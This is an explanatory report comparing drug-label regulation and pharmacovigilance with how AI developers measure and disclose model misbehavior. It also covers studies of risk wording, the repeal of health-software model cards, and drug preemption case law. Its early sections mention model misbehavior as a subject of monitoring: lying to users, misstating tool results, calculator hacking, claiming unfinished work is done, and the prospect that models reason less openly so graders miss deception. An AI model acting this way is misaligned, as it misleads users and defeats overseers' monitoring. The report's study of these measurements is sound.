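Suppose that 35 replies in 100,000 are bad and a grader catches 80% of them, or 28. If the grader also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 good replies, it adds about 100 false alarms. The reported rate would be about 128 per 100,000, nearly four times the true rate. OpenAI used graders that it had validated for earlier system cards, and it acknowledges that they may be imperfect. A label based on such counts should show, next to each figure, how often the grader misses bad replies and how often it flags good ones.

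A forecast can succeed even when the grader is inaccurate. If the grader misses half of a model's lies both before and after release, the forecast and the result can match while both are half the true rate. Graders also depend on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, after which it could no longer quietly revise them. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but, according to the researchers, nobody on the team had looked at the results. The published comparison uses the second set. The first set had no statistically significant advantage over forecasts based on OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. The second set did, but the advantage became borderline once the researchers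 corrected a mistake in the rival forecasts, and they say it should not count as confirmation. Drug regulators insist on fixed analysis plans because choices like these can change a result, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the choices it made.

Misbehavior rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the researchers found that the rate varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. Users' requests change, and OpenAI adjusts the models' standing instructions after release. A published rate would therefore need a date range and updates.

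#### Finding new kinds of misbehavior

The 20 categories cover only problems that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI also ran an automated audit of the GPT-5.4 conversations to look for others and found no new type. The researchers calculate that the audit should have caught anything that occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or roughly 20 times in their sample. This assumes that the audit never misses a behavior that appears at least ten times. They have little evidence for that assumption. Their method did detect calculator hacking in a retrospective test, but that is the only new misbehavior they know of from these releases.

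There is little time to find such problems. OpenAI released the four models within about seven months, while half of the first safety events in Downing's study took more than four years to emerge. But a popular model gets more use in a week than most drugs get in a year, so rare faults can show up quickly if someone is looking for them.

A developer could also run its own version of EAGLES, the Chantix trial, by randomly assigning users to the old or new model for a few weeks and grading both sets of conversations. Unlike a simple before-and-after comparison, this would remove differences in who uses each model and what they ask. It would be much cheaper than EAGLES, and websites already test new designs this way.

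### Monitoring coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because an agent may call tools hundreds of times in one session, and what it does next depends on what they return. Testing an unreleased model on live systems instead could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues tried to solve this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. They restarted each session with a new model and had a second model imitate the tools' responses. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the time, and a database of past tool responses. It could also read from some network services but not change anything on them.

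To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a third model pairs of endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to chance. Simulated reruns of GPT-5.4 also gave misbehavior rates similar to those in its real sessions. This is a good check of the simulation, but forecasting a different model's behavior is harder. The researchers published forecasts for GPT-5.5, which can now be compared with real sessions.

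Employees are convenient to monitor because their employer can keep the complete code and logs. But they are unusual users, a little like the healthy volunteers in an early drug trial, and may notice and correct mistakes that a customer would miss. The Hugging Face break-in also showed that logs help only if somebody acts on them.

### Monitoring by capability

A general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks, too many to monitor separately. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals monitor the abilities that many tasks rely on, such as summarizing, translating or answering questions.

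They argue that the usual approach to monitoring comes from older medical software built for a single task, such as predicting sepsis. Developers trained that software on a particular group of patients, so people expected it to get worse as the patients changed. Language models were not trained for a particular hospital task or population, so the same decline can't be assumed. These models can still fail in new settings, but less predictably.

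The main example is an imagined hospital that uses one model to summarize hospital stays, draft notes from doctor visits and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the errors from all three tasks, it finds that they occur when the input is too long, and it fixes all three by shortening the input.

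A hypothetical example shows why pooling helps. Suppose that each of three tasks produces 2,000 documents a month, of which 20 (1%) normally have something missing. One month the counts are 26, 27 and 27. Chance alone would produce an excess of that size in a single task roughly one time in ten, so nobody investigates. But the combined count is 80 instead of the usual 60, which chance would produce only about one time in a hundred.

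Drug regulators pool evidence across related drugs. After case reports linked several anticoagulants to serious uterine bleeding, a Sentinel study followed, and in 2021 the FDA had the labels revised for the whole class, according to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*. The AI equivalent would be to check related models when one is found to have a fault. Kellogg and colleagues recommend this because many models share training data and methods.

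Pooling data across tasks should also work for propensities. OpenAI's categories already apply across tasks, since a model can misstate a tool's results whether it is planning a trip or analyzing a spreadsheet. But the average can hide a problem if a model often invents results in one task and almost never in the other nine. A hospital would want both the pooled rate and the rate for each important task.

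Kellogg and colleagues offer no data from a hospital that has tried their approach, and much of it remains to be worked out. Nobody has agreed on a full list of capabilities or on how many errors should trigger an investigation. They suggest that other AI models screen the output and that people review what those models flag, but the screening models would need monitoring too. They expect that very high-risk uses will still need task-specific monitoring and human oversight. Hospitals may not know when a vendor has changed the model, so they could be pooling errors from two different products.

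## Studies of whether people read and understand warnings

An accurate rate of harm is useful only if people read it, understand it and act sensibly on it. Researchers have tested drug warnings on patients and consumers for more than 20 years, and have found that the official words for frequency mislead many readers and that a short table of numbers works much better. Prominent warnings can also have unintended effects, and researchers still disagree about whether one on antidepressants did more harm than good. The United States has made one large attempt at mandatory labels for AI, in hospital software. The government decided to end it less than two years after it began.

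### What readers think "common" means

European drug leaflets describe how often side effects occur with words such as "common" and "rare", each of which regulators define as a range of frequencies. In the early 2000s, the British researchers Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry began testing whether readers understood the words that way.

In an early experiment by Berry and colleagues, 268 people aged 18 to 55 imagined taking a medicine for a throat or ear infection. Each saw all five official terms, from "very common" to "very rare", and estimated the chance of a side effect. Groups differed in the severity of the side effect and in whether they answered with a percentage or a frequency, according to *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions*. Berry, Knapp and Raynor reported in the Lancet in 2002 that people put "common" at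 45% on average and "very rare" at 4%. Officially, "common" means 1% to 10% and "very rare" means less than 1 in 10,000, so the average estimate for "very rare" was at least 400 times too high.

Healthy volunteers imagining an illness may not behave like patients, but a later experiment with 120 people who were taking statins, which lower cholesterol, found the same problem. Some of them read a word and others the equivalent number. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 systematic review, gives their average estimates:

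| Word | Official meaning | Estimate after reading the word | Estimate after reading a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% to 10% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Numbers helped a great deal, but people who read the number for the rare side effect still put the risk at 2.1% on average, more than 20 times the top of the official band. A few confused readers could account for much of the overestimate. If 19 people out of 20 answered 0.1% and the other answered 40%, the average would be 2.1%.

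Other experiments in the review had similar results. Two randomized web studies, with 148 and 137 participants, again found that readers gave higher estimates when risks were described in words. They also suggested that some readers do better with natural frequencies, such as "3 in 1,000", than with percentages. In a study of 187 people, exact frequencies led to more accurate estimates than words for only two of four side effects, but readers were more satisfied with the information. A study of 134 people compared exact frequencies with numerical bands for the cancer drug tamoxifen, and exact frequencies did better for only two of four side effects.

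The wording can also affect what people say they would do. The meta-analysis *Words or numbers?* combined seven comparisons with 532 observations and found that words had a larger effect than numbers on the decision to take a drug. The decisions were hypothetical, so it isn't clear how many patients would leave a prescription unfilled.

*How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?* reports a national survey of adults in England. Respondents commonly overestimated their own risk from the official wording, especially if they were women, had less education or believed they were sensitive to medicines. But how they interpreted a word had little bearing on whether they expected to get side effects themselves. Someone may take "common" to mean 30% and still not expect the side effect themselves. Studies that measure only how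 people interpret the words could therefore exaggerate how much the wording matters.

AI developers have no official frequency words, so they can write that a model "rarely" misleads users without committing to a number. If readers interpret the word as the statin patients did, some will think the model misleads users in nearly one conversation out of five. Developers would then benefit from precise wording too. Companies that buy AI models may be better with numbers than patients are, but that would need to be tested.

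### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two physicians at Dartmouth Medical School, took the use of numbers further. Their "drug facts box" is a one-page table that shows what happened to people who took a drug beside what happened to people who took a placebo or another drug. It covers benefits as well as harms. A box for a sleeping pill might contain these rows (the numbers are invented):

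| | Placebo | Sleeping pill |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fall asleep | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Dizziness | 3% | 10% |
| Headache | 12% | 13% |

The placebo column shows that the pill causes few of the headaches and most of the dizziness. The reader can also decide whether falling asleep 15 minutes sooner is worth a 7-point increase in the risk of dizziness.

Dartmouth Medicine reported that in an early test of such a table, more than 66% of people chose the better drug in two scenarios that required comparing percentages. Two thirds of those with some college education answered at least four of five questions correctly, compared with half of those with only a high-school degree. These results are respectable for a table of trial data, but half of the less educated readers got at least two questions wrong.

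Schwartz and Woloshin then ran two randomized trials, published in 2009 in the Annals of Internal Medicine. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a consumer health site, the participants were adults aged 35 to 70, with 231 in a trial using advertisements for heartburn drugs and 219 in one using advertisements for drugs to prevent heart disease. Participants received printed advertisements for two drugs and answered questions by mail. The control group's advertisements came with the usual "brief summary", the fine print about risks, while the other group's came with a drug facts box instead.

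In the heart trial, 72% of the people with the box correctly identified how much a drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the control group. Dartmouth Medicine reported that 65% of the control group overestimated the benefit by a factor of 10 or more. In the heartburn trial, 70% of the people with the box recognized that one drug was a lot more effective than the other, compared with 8% of the control group. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of the people with the box chose the better one, compared with 31% of the control group.

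The box also improved understanding of harms. Among people given the box, 80% recognized that the two heartburn drugs had similar side effects, compared with 38% of the controls. The controls had the companies' own fine print about side effects, so a lack of disclosure can't explain their lower score.

These are large effects, and random assignment makes it hard to explain them away. But the researchers asked participants to look at the material and answer questions about it, while a patient at home can throw the leaflet away. The trials show that people can use a good table, but not how many would read one without being asked.

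A drug facts box also has to contain the right numbers. FDA reviewers may spend up to a year evaluating the data on a drug's benefits and harms, but Schwartz and Woloshin argued in the New England Journal of Medicine that information often gets lost between this review and the approved label (Dartmouth Medical School, 2009). An approved label may therefore lack the most useful facts even when the regulator has them. In 2010 Congress told the FDA's parent department to consider requiring a summary like the drug facts box. The department replied the following year that it needed more research.

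For an AI model, the second column could show results for the previous model or for a harmless version of the same test. System cards usually include such comparisons, but readers may have to find them in separate charts with different scales and denominators.

### Why labels list too much

*A quantitative analysis of adverse events and "overwarning" in drug labeling* (Duke, Friedlin and Ryan, 2011) used software to count the side effects listed on about 5,600 US drug labels. The average label listed about 70, and one listed 525. Labels for commonly prescribed drugs listed more than average, perhaps because more people take these drugs, so more suspected reactions are noticed.

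Some of these entries describe serious harms that the drug causes. Others are complaints such as headaches, which people get whether or not they take anything. The FDA advises against listing every reported event, but a company has good reason to do it anyway. A patient who suffers a side effect that wasn't on the label may sue for failure to warn, claiming that the company is liable because it didn't mention a risk it knew or should have known about. A patient seems much less likely to win a lawsuit because the label mentioned too many risks. An extra entry costs the company almost nothing, except perhaps a few sales, and could help it defend against a later lawsuit.

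Every doubtful side effect on a label makes the rest of the list a little less useful to readers, even though US labels help doctors by putting the gravest risks first. Real doctors don't read at random, but suppose one remembers five side effects from a label, picked more or less at random. If the label lists 10, the doctor has a 50% chance of remembering the most dangerous one. If it lists 70, the chance falls to about 7%. Doubtful entries also make the list less useful to a doctor trying to work out whether a patient's new symptom comes from the drug.

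Some patients want a shorter list of side effects, while others want the full list. *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information in Australian Consumer Medicine Information leaflets* reports that some consumers said seeing all the side-effect information helps them make an informed decision, and that they like it sorted by likelihood and severity. A short summary followed by the full list can satisfy both groups, and US labels have opened with a page of "Highlights" since the FDA redesigned them in 2006.

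System cards have also grown long. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 was about 120 pages. Much of that length is useful, because outside researchers need the test conditions to interpret a rate. But the length also lets a developer put an alarming result on page 90 and later say truthfully that it disclosed the result. A rule that only required disclosure would encourage this, so a label for AI would need some limit on what goes at the front.

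### The boxed warning on antidepressants

In October 2004, the FDA ordered a boxed warning on antidepressants about suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and adolescents. It had pooled 24 short placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% on placebo, and none of the patients died by suicide. In 2007, the agency extended the warning to adults under 25.

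The trial evidence for a short-term risk is fairly good, but the warning's effect is disputed. Depression itself can lead to suicide, so a warning that frightened doctors and parents away from treatment could cause more deaths than it prevented.

In *Early evidence on the effects of regulators' suicidality warnings*, Gibbons, Brown and colleagues (2007) found that prescriptions of the most common type of antidepressant for young people fell by about 22% in the United States and the Netherlands after the warnings. The US youth suicide rate rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004. Critics pointed out that most of the fall in US prescriptions came in 2005, after the rise in suicides, and so couldn't have caused it.

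Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) used a better design, an interrupted time series, in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*. Their records came from 11 US health plans from 2000 to 2010 and covered about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults. For each group, they fitted a trend to the years before the warnings, extended it, and compared it with what happened.

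| Group | Antidepressant use, second year after the warnings | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 31% below trend | 22% above trend |
| Young adults | 24% below trend | 34% above trend |
| Older adults | 15% below trend | No significant change |

The figure for older adults may be the most informative for label designers, because their use of antidepressants also fell even though the warning did not apply to them. Doctors and patients seem to have reacted to the general message that antidepressants are dangerous, which they probably got from the news as much as from the label.

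The evidence that the warning increased suicidal behavior is weaker. Lu and colleagues used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts, because the insurance records often didn't show whether an injury was deliberate. Catherine Barber, Matthew Miller and Deborah Azrael of Harvard objected that this is a poor substitute because it includes accidents and recreational overdoses and leaves out attempts by other means, including overdoses of ordinary painkillers. They also noted that national surveys and hospital data showed no similar rise in self-harm by young people. The increase among adolescents was only about 2 cases per 100,000, and Lu and colleagues found no change in deaths by suicide in any group.

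The method also assumes that the old trend would have continued. Suppose antidepressant use among teenagers was 4% in the first year, 5% in the second and 6% in the third (invented numbers). Continuing that trend gives 8% two years later. If use stays at 6% instead, the estimate is a 25% fall, even though the share of teenagers taking the drugs hasn't dropped. Actual use had been rising quickly before the warnings, and it may have been about to level off anyway.

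In *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), Soumerai and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. They concluded that the warnings had reduced diagnosis and treatment of depression and increased suicidal behavior, and they urged the FDA to reconsider the boxed warning. The drop in treatment is persuasive because it is consistent across studies. The conclusion about suicidal behavior is less persuasive because several of the studies share the weaknesses described above and Soumerai was also an author of the 2014 study.

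The boxed warning very likely reduced treatment, including among people it didn't cover, and it may or may not have increased suicidal behavior. The FDA's decision to remove the box from Chantix, the stop-smoking drug, reflected a similar worry about scaring people away from a treatment that works. AI warnings could have a similar effect. If a developer publishes an alarming rate of deception for its model, some customers will switch to a competitor's model. If that competitor hasn't published a rate, those customers may end up with a worse model.

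### The label on hospital software

The largest US experiment with mandatory AI labels began on January 1, 2025. It covered predictive tools in certified health-record software, such as alerts for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and scores for a patient's risk of returning to the hospital. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which was in charge, is part of the same federal department as the FDA.

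Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in certain Medicare programs. More than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). HTI-1, the rule that created the labels, therefore reached nearly every US hospital.

The software had to make 31 facts, called source attributes, available to its users for each predictive tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes these attributes, which included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks and limits, the data it learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer would monitor it. People called the result a "model card", and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. Its content was closer to a drug's prescribing information, since it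 stated an intended use, risks and evidence. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop both requirements as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5. It issued the final rule on October 26, 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026; Federal Register document 2026-21943) presents the cuts as a way to relieve developers of burdens and promote innovation. The removal of the model card takes effect on December 28, according to Nonalgorithmic.

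ONC originally wanted to eliminate 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revise seven, Healthcare Dive reported. The final rule cut only 14 and revised seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The model card was among the cuts, even though a large majority of the public comments on it opposed its removal.

#### The agency's evidence

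ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, gave several reasons in the proposed rule:

- Software developers reported that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use the information while caring for patients.
- The office knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute.
- It also knew of no public evidence that the labels had improved care, for instance by leading a hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients.
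- The rule applied to certified software but not to many other companies selling similar AI tools.
- An executive order from January 2025 required agencies to review rules that could hold back American AI.

The second of these is an absence of evidence, and hardly anyone had looked for any. The labels had been in use for less than a year when the office wrote the proposal. The software could presumably have counted how often users opened them, but the proposal cited no counts. The office based its claim about busy clinicians on a letter from the EHR Association, a trade group of the companies that had to produce the labels. The association (2026) later said it was pleased that the final rule adopted a number of its recommendations. The claim is still believable, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert is unlikely to stop to read about the training data.

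The office had also once estimated that labels could save up to $3 billion over 10 years for sepsis alone, because hospitals would choose more accurate tools. In the proposal, it said it understood that these benefits were not being realized. A hospital may keep its software for many years, so labels probably could not have changed many purchases in the first 11 months.

By the time of the final rule, the office held that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule should address the safety of algorithms. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government estimates savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, which is the present value of about $108 million a year continuing forever. This figure isn't directly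 comparable to the $3 billion, which was an estimate for one disease over 10 years.

#### Who the readers were

Opponents of the repeal replied that the office had counted the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that some public comments argued the label was really for a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. These teams could ask for the evidence before a tool went live, then compare the developer's promises with what the tool did. The $3 billion estimate also assumed that savings would come from organizations choosing better tools.

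Some evidence suggests that such teams did use the labels. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to governing AI at academic medical centers, makes the source attributes a required item when a hospital considers a clinical AI tool. It also says that the rule led several major centers' AI programs to adopt the model card as a standard format. The guide shows what hospitals are advised to do, not how many did so, but it weakens the suggestion that nobody used the labels.

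A hospital typically has a committee of doctors and pharmacists that decides which drugs to stock, and its members read the evidence so that each doctor doesn't have to. One careful reader on such a committee can protect thousands of patients who never see a label. Counting how many clinicians open an AI model card would likewise miss the benefit to people who rely on someone else having read it.

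After the repeal, a hospital can still demand the same 31 facts in its contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends doing so. A large hospital system may well get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and perhaps nobody on staff who knows what to ask for. The FDA's review of medical devices doesn't fully make up for the repeal, since many of these tools fall outside it.

Hospitals will also have to do more of their own monitoring. HTI-5 ends the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools, along with federal checks on whether developers watch for declining performance. This could matter more than the label. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but 84% were approved after human review, so reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's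 refusals. The vendors are paid partly from the savings on denied care. A label might have disclosed that arrangement, but the reversals could have been found only in records of the tool in use.

### Who reads a system card

Most readers of system cards seem to be specialists. METR took nearly half of the incidents on its public list from Anthropic's system cards, and journalists used one to report the sandbox results for Claude Mythos 5.2. These readers can pass important findings on to people who would never open a 100-page document. They can also get the findings wrong, for example by treating a test result as the rate of a behavior in ordinary use.

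Researchers have better evidence on how complete AI documentation is. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclosed about their main models and how they built and distributed them. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed the criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Drug companies have to report roughly this last kind of information after a drug goes on sale.

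Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out the sections on limitations and evaluation. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, downloads tended to rise afterward. This suggests that some people look at the cards before choosing a model, though downloads can rise for other reasons.

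Neither study tested whether readers understood what they read. A developer could test this cheaply by copying the drug facts box trials. It could give half of a group of corporate buyers the full system cards for two models and the rest a one-page table of the same results, then ask everyone which model more often claims to have finished work that it hasn't. To find out whether people would read the table without being asked, the developer could put it on its website and count how many customers open it before they buy.

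## Court decisions on drug labels and preemption

Drug companies list so many side effects partly because patients sue over the ones left out. Juries decide these failure-to-warn cases under state law. The company often raises a preemption defense, arguing that a state jury can't demand a different label from the one the FDA approved. The US Supreme Court has ruled on this defense repeatedly since 2008, most recently in June 2026. The outcome can depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed a brand-name drug or a generic.

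### Express and implied preemption

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. This applies to lawsuits as well as to state statutes. A jury that makes a company pay damages for leaving out a warning is enforcing a state-law duty to include it, and the Supreme Court treats that duty as a state requirement.

Preemption is express when Congress writes a clause that bars certain state rules. A judge then decides whether the clause covers the lawsuit. Preemption is implied when Congress wrote no such clause but state and federal law still conflict. A company may be unable to obey both, or the state rule may get in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve.

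Congress has never passed a clause that generally preempts injury lawsuits over prescription drugs, so drug companies mostly argue impossibility. To win on that argument, a company has to show that federal law would have stopped it from adding the warning the patient wanted. Most drug cases therefore depend on an FDA rule about when a company can change its label.

### Changing a warning before the FDA approves it

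A company normally needs the FDA's approval before it makes a significant change to a label. Under 21 CFR 314.70, a brand-name company can make the change without waiting for approval if it is adding or strengthening a warning, a contraindication, an adverse reaction, or an instruction for safer use. The company files the new text and may start using it as soon as the FDA receives it. The agency reviews the change afterwards and can reject it.

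The company can do this only based on "newly acquired information", meaning information it has not already given the FDA. This can come from new trials, new reports of adverse events or a new analysis of old data, but it must show risks that are more severe, more frequent or of a different type than those the company had already reported to the agency. The company also needs reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, which is the usual standard for a warning.

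Suppose the maker of an antibiotic receives 30 reports of liver failure after the drug goes on sale. If the reports suggest a greater risk than its earlier submissions to the FDA did, the company can warn doctors this month without asking the agency first. If the FDA already had the same reports and analysis when it approved the current label, the company has no new information and needs approval before adding the warning. It also generally needs approval to change the "Highlights" page at the front of the label, so it usually can't add a boxed warning on its own.

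Until 2007, the FDA could not order a company to strengthen a label. It could negotiate, or threaten to take the drug off the market, which was a drastic step if the drug helped many people. That year, Congress gave it the power to order safety changes. Once the agency notifies a company of new safety information, the company has 30 days to propose new text or explain why the label doesn't need to change. If talks fail, the FDA can issue an order.

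Congress added that this power does not relieve companies of their own responsibility to keep labels up to date. Either the company or the regulator can therefore start a change, and much of the argument in court is about which of them should have done so.

### Medical devices: Riegel v. Medtronic (2008)

In 1996, a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to open a blocked artery in Charles Riegel's heart. The label advised against using the device in arteries as calcified as his and set a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated the balloon to ten atmospheres, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, manufacture and labeling.

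A 1976 law on medical devices expressly bars states from imposing any requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones and relates to its safety or effectiveness. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review for devices, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application.

The Court ruled 8 to 1 for Medtronic. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that premarket approval imposes federal requirements, because a company must then make the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it. The Riegels' claims would have added state requirements to those, so the clause blocked them. Scalia also argued that a jury sees the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped, so it is poorly placed to weigh the device's harms against its benefits.

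The ruling has two limits. First, most devices reach the market through a much quicker process, in which the company shows that its product is similar to an existing one. The Court had held in 1996 that this process did not impose the same kind of requirements, so makers of those devices get far less protection from lawsuits. Second, patients can still bring what lawyers call a parallel claim if a company broke the FDA's own rules, because a state duty that matches a federal one adds nothing to it.

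Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. She thought Congress passed the clause to stop states from running their own approval systems for devices and did not mean to take away injured patients' right to sue.

### Brand-name drugs: Wyeth v. Levine (2009)

Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic in 2000 with a migraine and nausea. A clinician tried to inject Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, directly into a vein, but the drug reached an artery and caused gangrene. Surgeons amputated her hand and then her forearm.

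Wyeth's label warned that the drug could cause gangrene if it entered an artery, but it did not tell clinicians to use a slow intravenous drip, which makes this injury much less likely. A jury decided that the warning was inadequate and awarded Levine $7.4 million. Wyeth argued that it could not have changed a label the FDA had approved.

The Court ruled 6 to 3 for Levine. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning under an FDA rule without waiting for permission. Before Levine's injury, at least 20 Phenergan injections had led to gangrene and an amputation, and Wyeth could have reanalyzed the risk as these cases accumulated. The FDA could have rejected the change later, but the Court required "clear evidence" that the FDA would have done so, and Wyeth had none.

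Wyeth also argued that lawsuits like Levine's would obstruct Congress's plan to leave labels to the FDA. The Court replied that Congress had known about such lawsuits for decades and had passed a preemption clause for medical devices in 1976, but never one for prescription drugs. In 2006, the FDA had claimed in the introduction to the rule that redesigned the label that its approval of a drug label preempted state lawsuits. It had not first given states a chance to comment, and the Court gave the claim no weight.

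Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, said that the FDA had known for decades about the danger of injecting Phenergan this way and had chosen to allow it. In his view, a jury was overruling that choice. His point about what the FDA knew is fair, but it is weaker as an argument for impossibility, because the FDA can allow one method of injection without forbidding a company to recommend a safer one.

### Generic drugs: PLIVA v. Mensing (2011) and Mutual v. Bartlett (2013)

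Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had prescriptions for Reglan, a stomach drug, and their pharmacists gave them the generic form, metoclopramide. Both women took the drug for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder. They presented evidence that up to 29% of people who take metoclopramide for that long develop the disorder. They argued that the labels should have carried a stronger warning.

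A generic company gets approval by showing that its product matches the brand-name drug, and it must use the same label. It can change its warnings only to match a change in the brand-name label. The women replied that the generic companies could at least have asked the FDA to strengthen the warning on every version of the drug.

The Court rejected this argument 5 to 4. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that state law required a safer label, and that asking the FDA for one would not have satisfied that duty. Impossibility depended on whether the companies could have changed the label independently, and they couldn't. He conceded that the result would make little sense to the two women, who could have sued if their pharmacists had given them Reglan.

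In 2004, Karen Bartlett took a generic version of the painkiller sulindac for a sore shoulder. It caused a reaction in which more than 60% of her skin burned off or became open wounds. She spent months in a medically induced coma and was left nearly blind. She won $21 million from Mutual Pharmaceutical by arguing that the drug's design was unreasonably dangerous.

The Court overturned the award, again by 5 to 4. Mutual could not redesign the drug, since a generic has to contain the same active ingredient as the original. The only other way to make it safer under New Hampshire law was to strengthen the warning, which Mutual could not do either. A lower court had suggested that Mutual could have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling sulindac. Alito, writing for the majority, rejected this argument because a company can always stop selling a drug, so by that logic it would never be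 impossible to obey both.

#### Same molecule, different rights

Suppose two sisters take metoclopramide for three years, read the same warning and develop the same disorder. The one who took brand-name Reglan can sue its maker, but the one who took a generic, perhaps because her insurer wouldn't pay for Reglan, generally can't sue the company that made her pills. Neither did anything to deserve the difference. Generics fill about nine in ten US prescriptions, so most patients are in the second sister's position.

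The law makes some exceptions. Some courts allow suits against a generic company that failed to copy a stronger warning added to the brand-name label. California lets patients who took a generic sue the brand-name company that wrote the label, and Massachusetts lets them do so if that company was reckless. Most courts elsewhere have rejected suits against the brand-name company because it neither made nor sold the generic.

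In 2013, the FDA proposed letting generic companies strengthen their own warnings, which would have removed the basis for the Mensing decision. It withdrew the proposal in 2018. As a result, when a brand-name company stops selling an old drug, the remaining generic companies can report new risks to the FDA but can't add warnings about them on their own.

Unlike generic drug makers, companies that build products on another developer's AI model can usually add their own warnings. For example, nobody requires a vendor of hospital software based on an OpenAI model to repeat OpenAI's system card word for word. The reasoning in Mensing would therefore not excuse the vendor for failing to warn.

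### Merck v. Albrecht (2019) and the Fosamax cases

The Wyeth decision left open what counts as clear evidence that the FDA would have refused a warning, and who decides whether that standard is met. Both questions came up in lawsuits over Fosamax, a Merck drug that strengthens bones in people with osteoporosis. Patients claimed that long-term use had caused atypical femoral fractures, an unusual type of thighbone break.

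In 2008, Merck asked the FDA for approval to mention fractures in two sections of the label. In 2009, the agency agreed to the adverse reactions entry but rejected Merck's proposed text for the warnings section. That text referred repeatedly to "stress fractures", and the FDA wrote that these might not be clearly related to the atypical fractures in the medical literature. It invited Merck to try again, but Merck withdrew the application. The label carried a warning about atypical femoral fractures only in 2011, after the FDA ordered it.

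Merck said the FDA's rejection of its proposed warning proved that the company could not have warned patients earlier. The patients said the FDA had rejected a badly worded warning about a minor injury and would have accepted a well-worded one about the serious injury. The US government supported Merck, while three former FDA officials argued that Merck had asked for a warning about a lesser injury, according to Citeline's *Product Liability Returning To Supreme Court*.

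The Supreme Court did not settle that dispute. It held that a judge, not a jury, must decide whether the FDA would have refused the warning, because the question mostly concerns the legal meaning of an agency's decision. It also explained what a company has to show. The law firm Dechert summarizes this as a two-part test:

1. The company fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning.
2. The FDA told the company that it would not approve the warning.

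All nine justices agreed that the lower court had to reconsider, though three did not join the main opinion. Alito, writing for those three, noted that the FDA can order label changes. He argued that if the agency knows about a risk and must act when a warning is justified, its inaction may show that it thought no warning was needed. This argument assumes that the FDA has looked closely at the risk, which may not be true for every old drug.

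#### After the decision

The trial judge again ruled for Merck, but the federal appeals court in Philadelphia reversed in 2024. Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test* explains that the appeals court found the FDA's letter ambiguous. The agency might have doubted that Fosamax caused the fractures, or it might only have objected that "stress fractures" described the wrong injury. The court said that in a close case, judges must choose the reading that lets the lawsuit continue.

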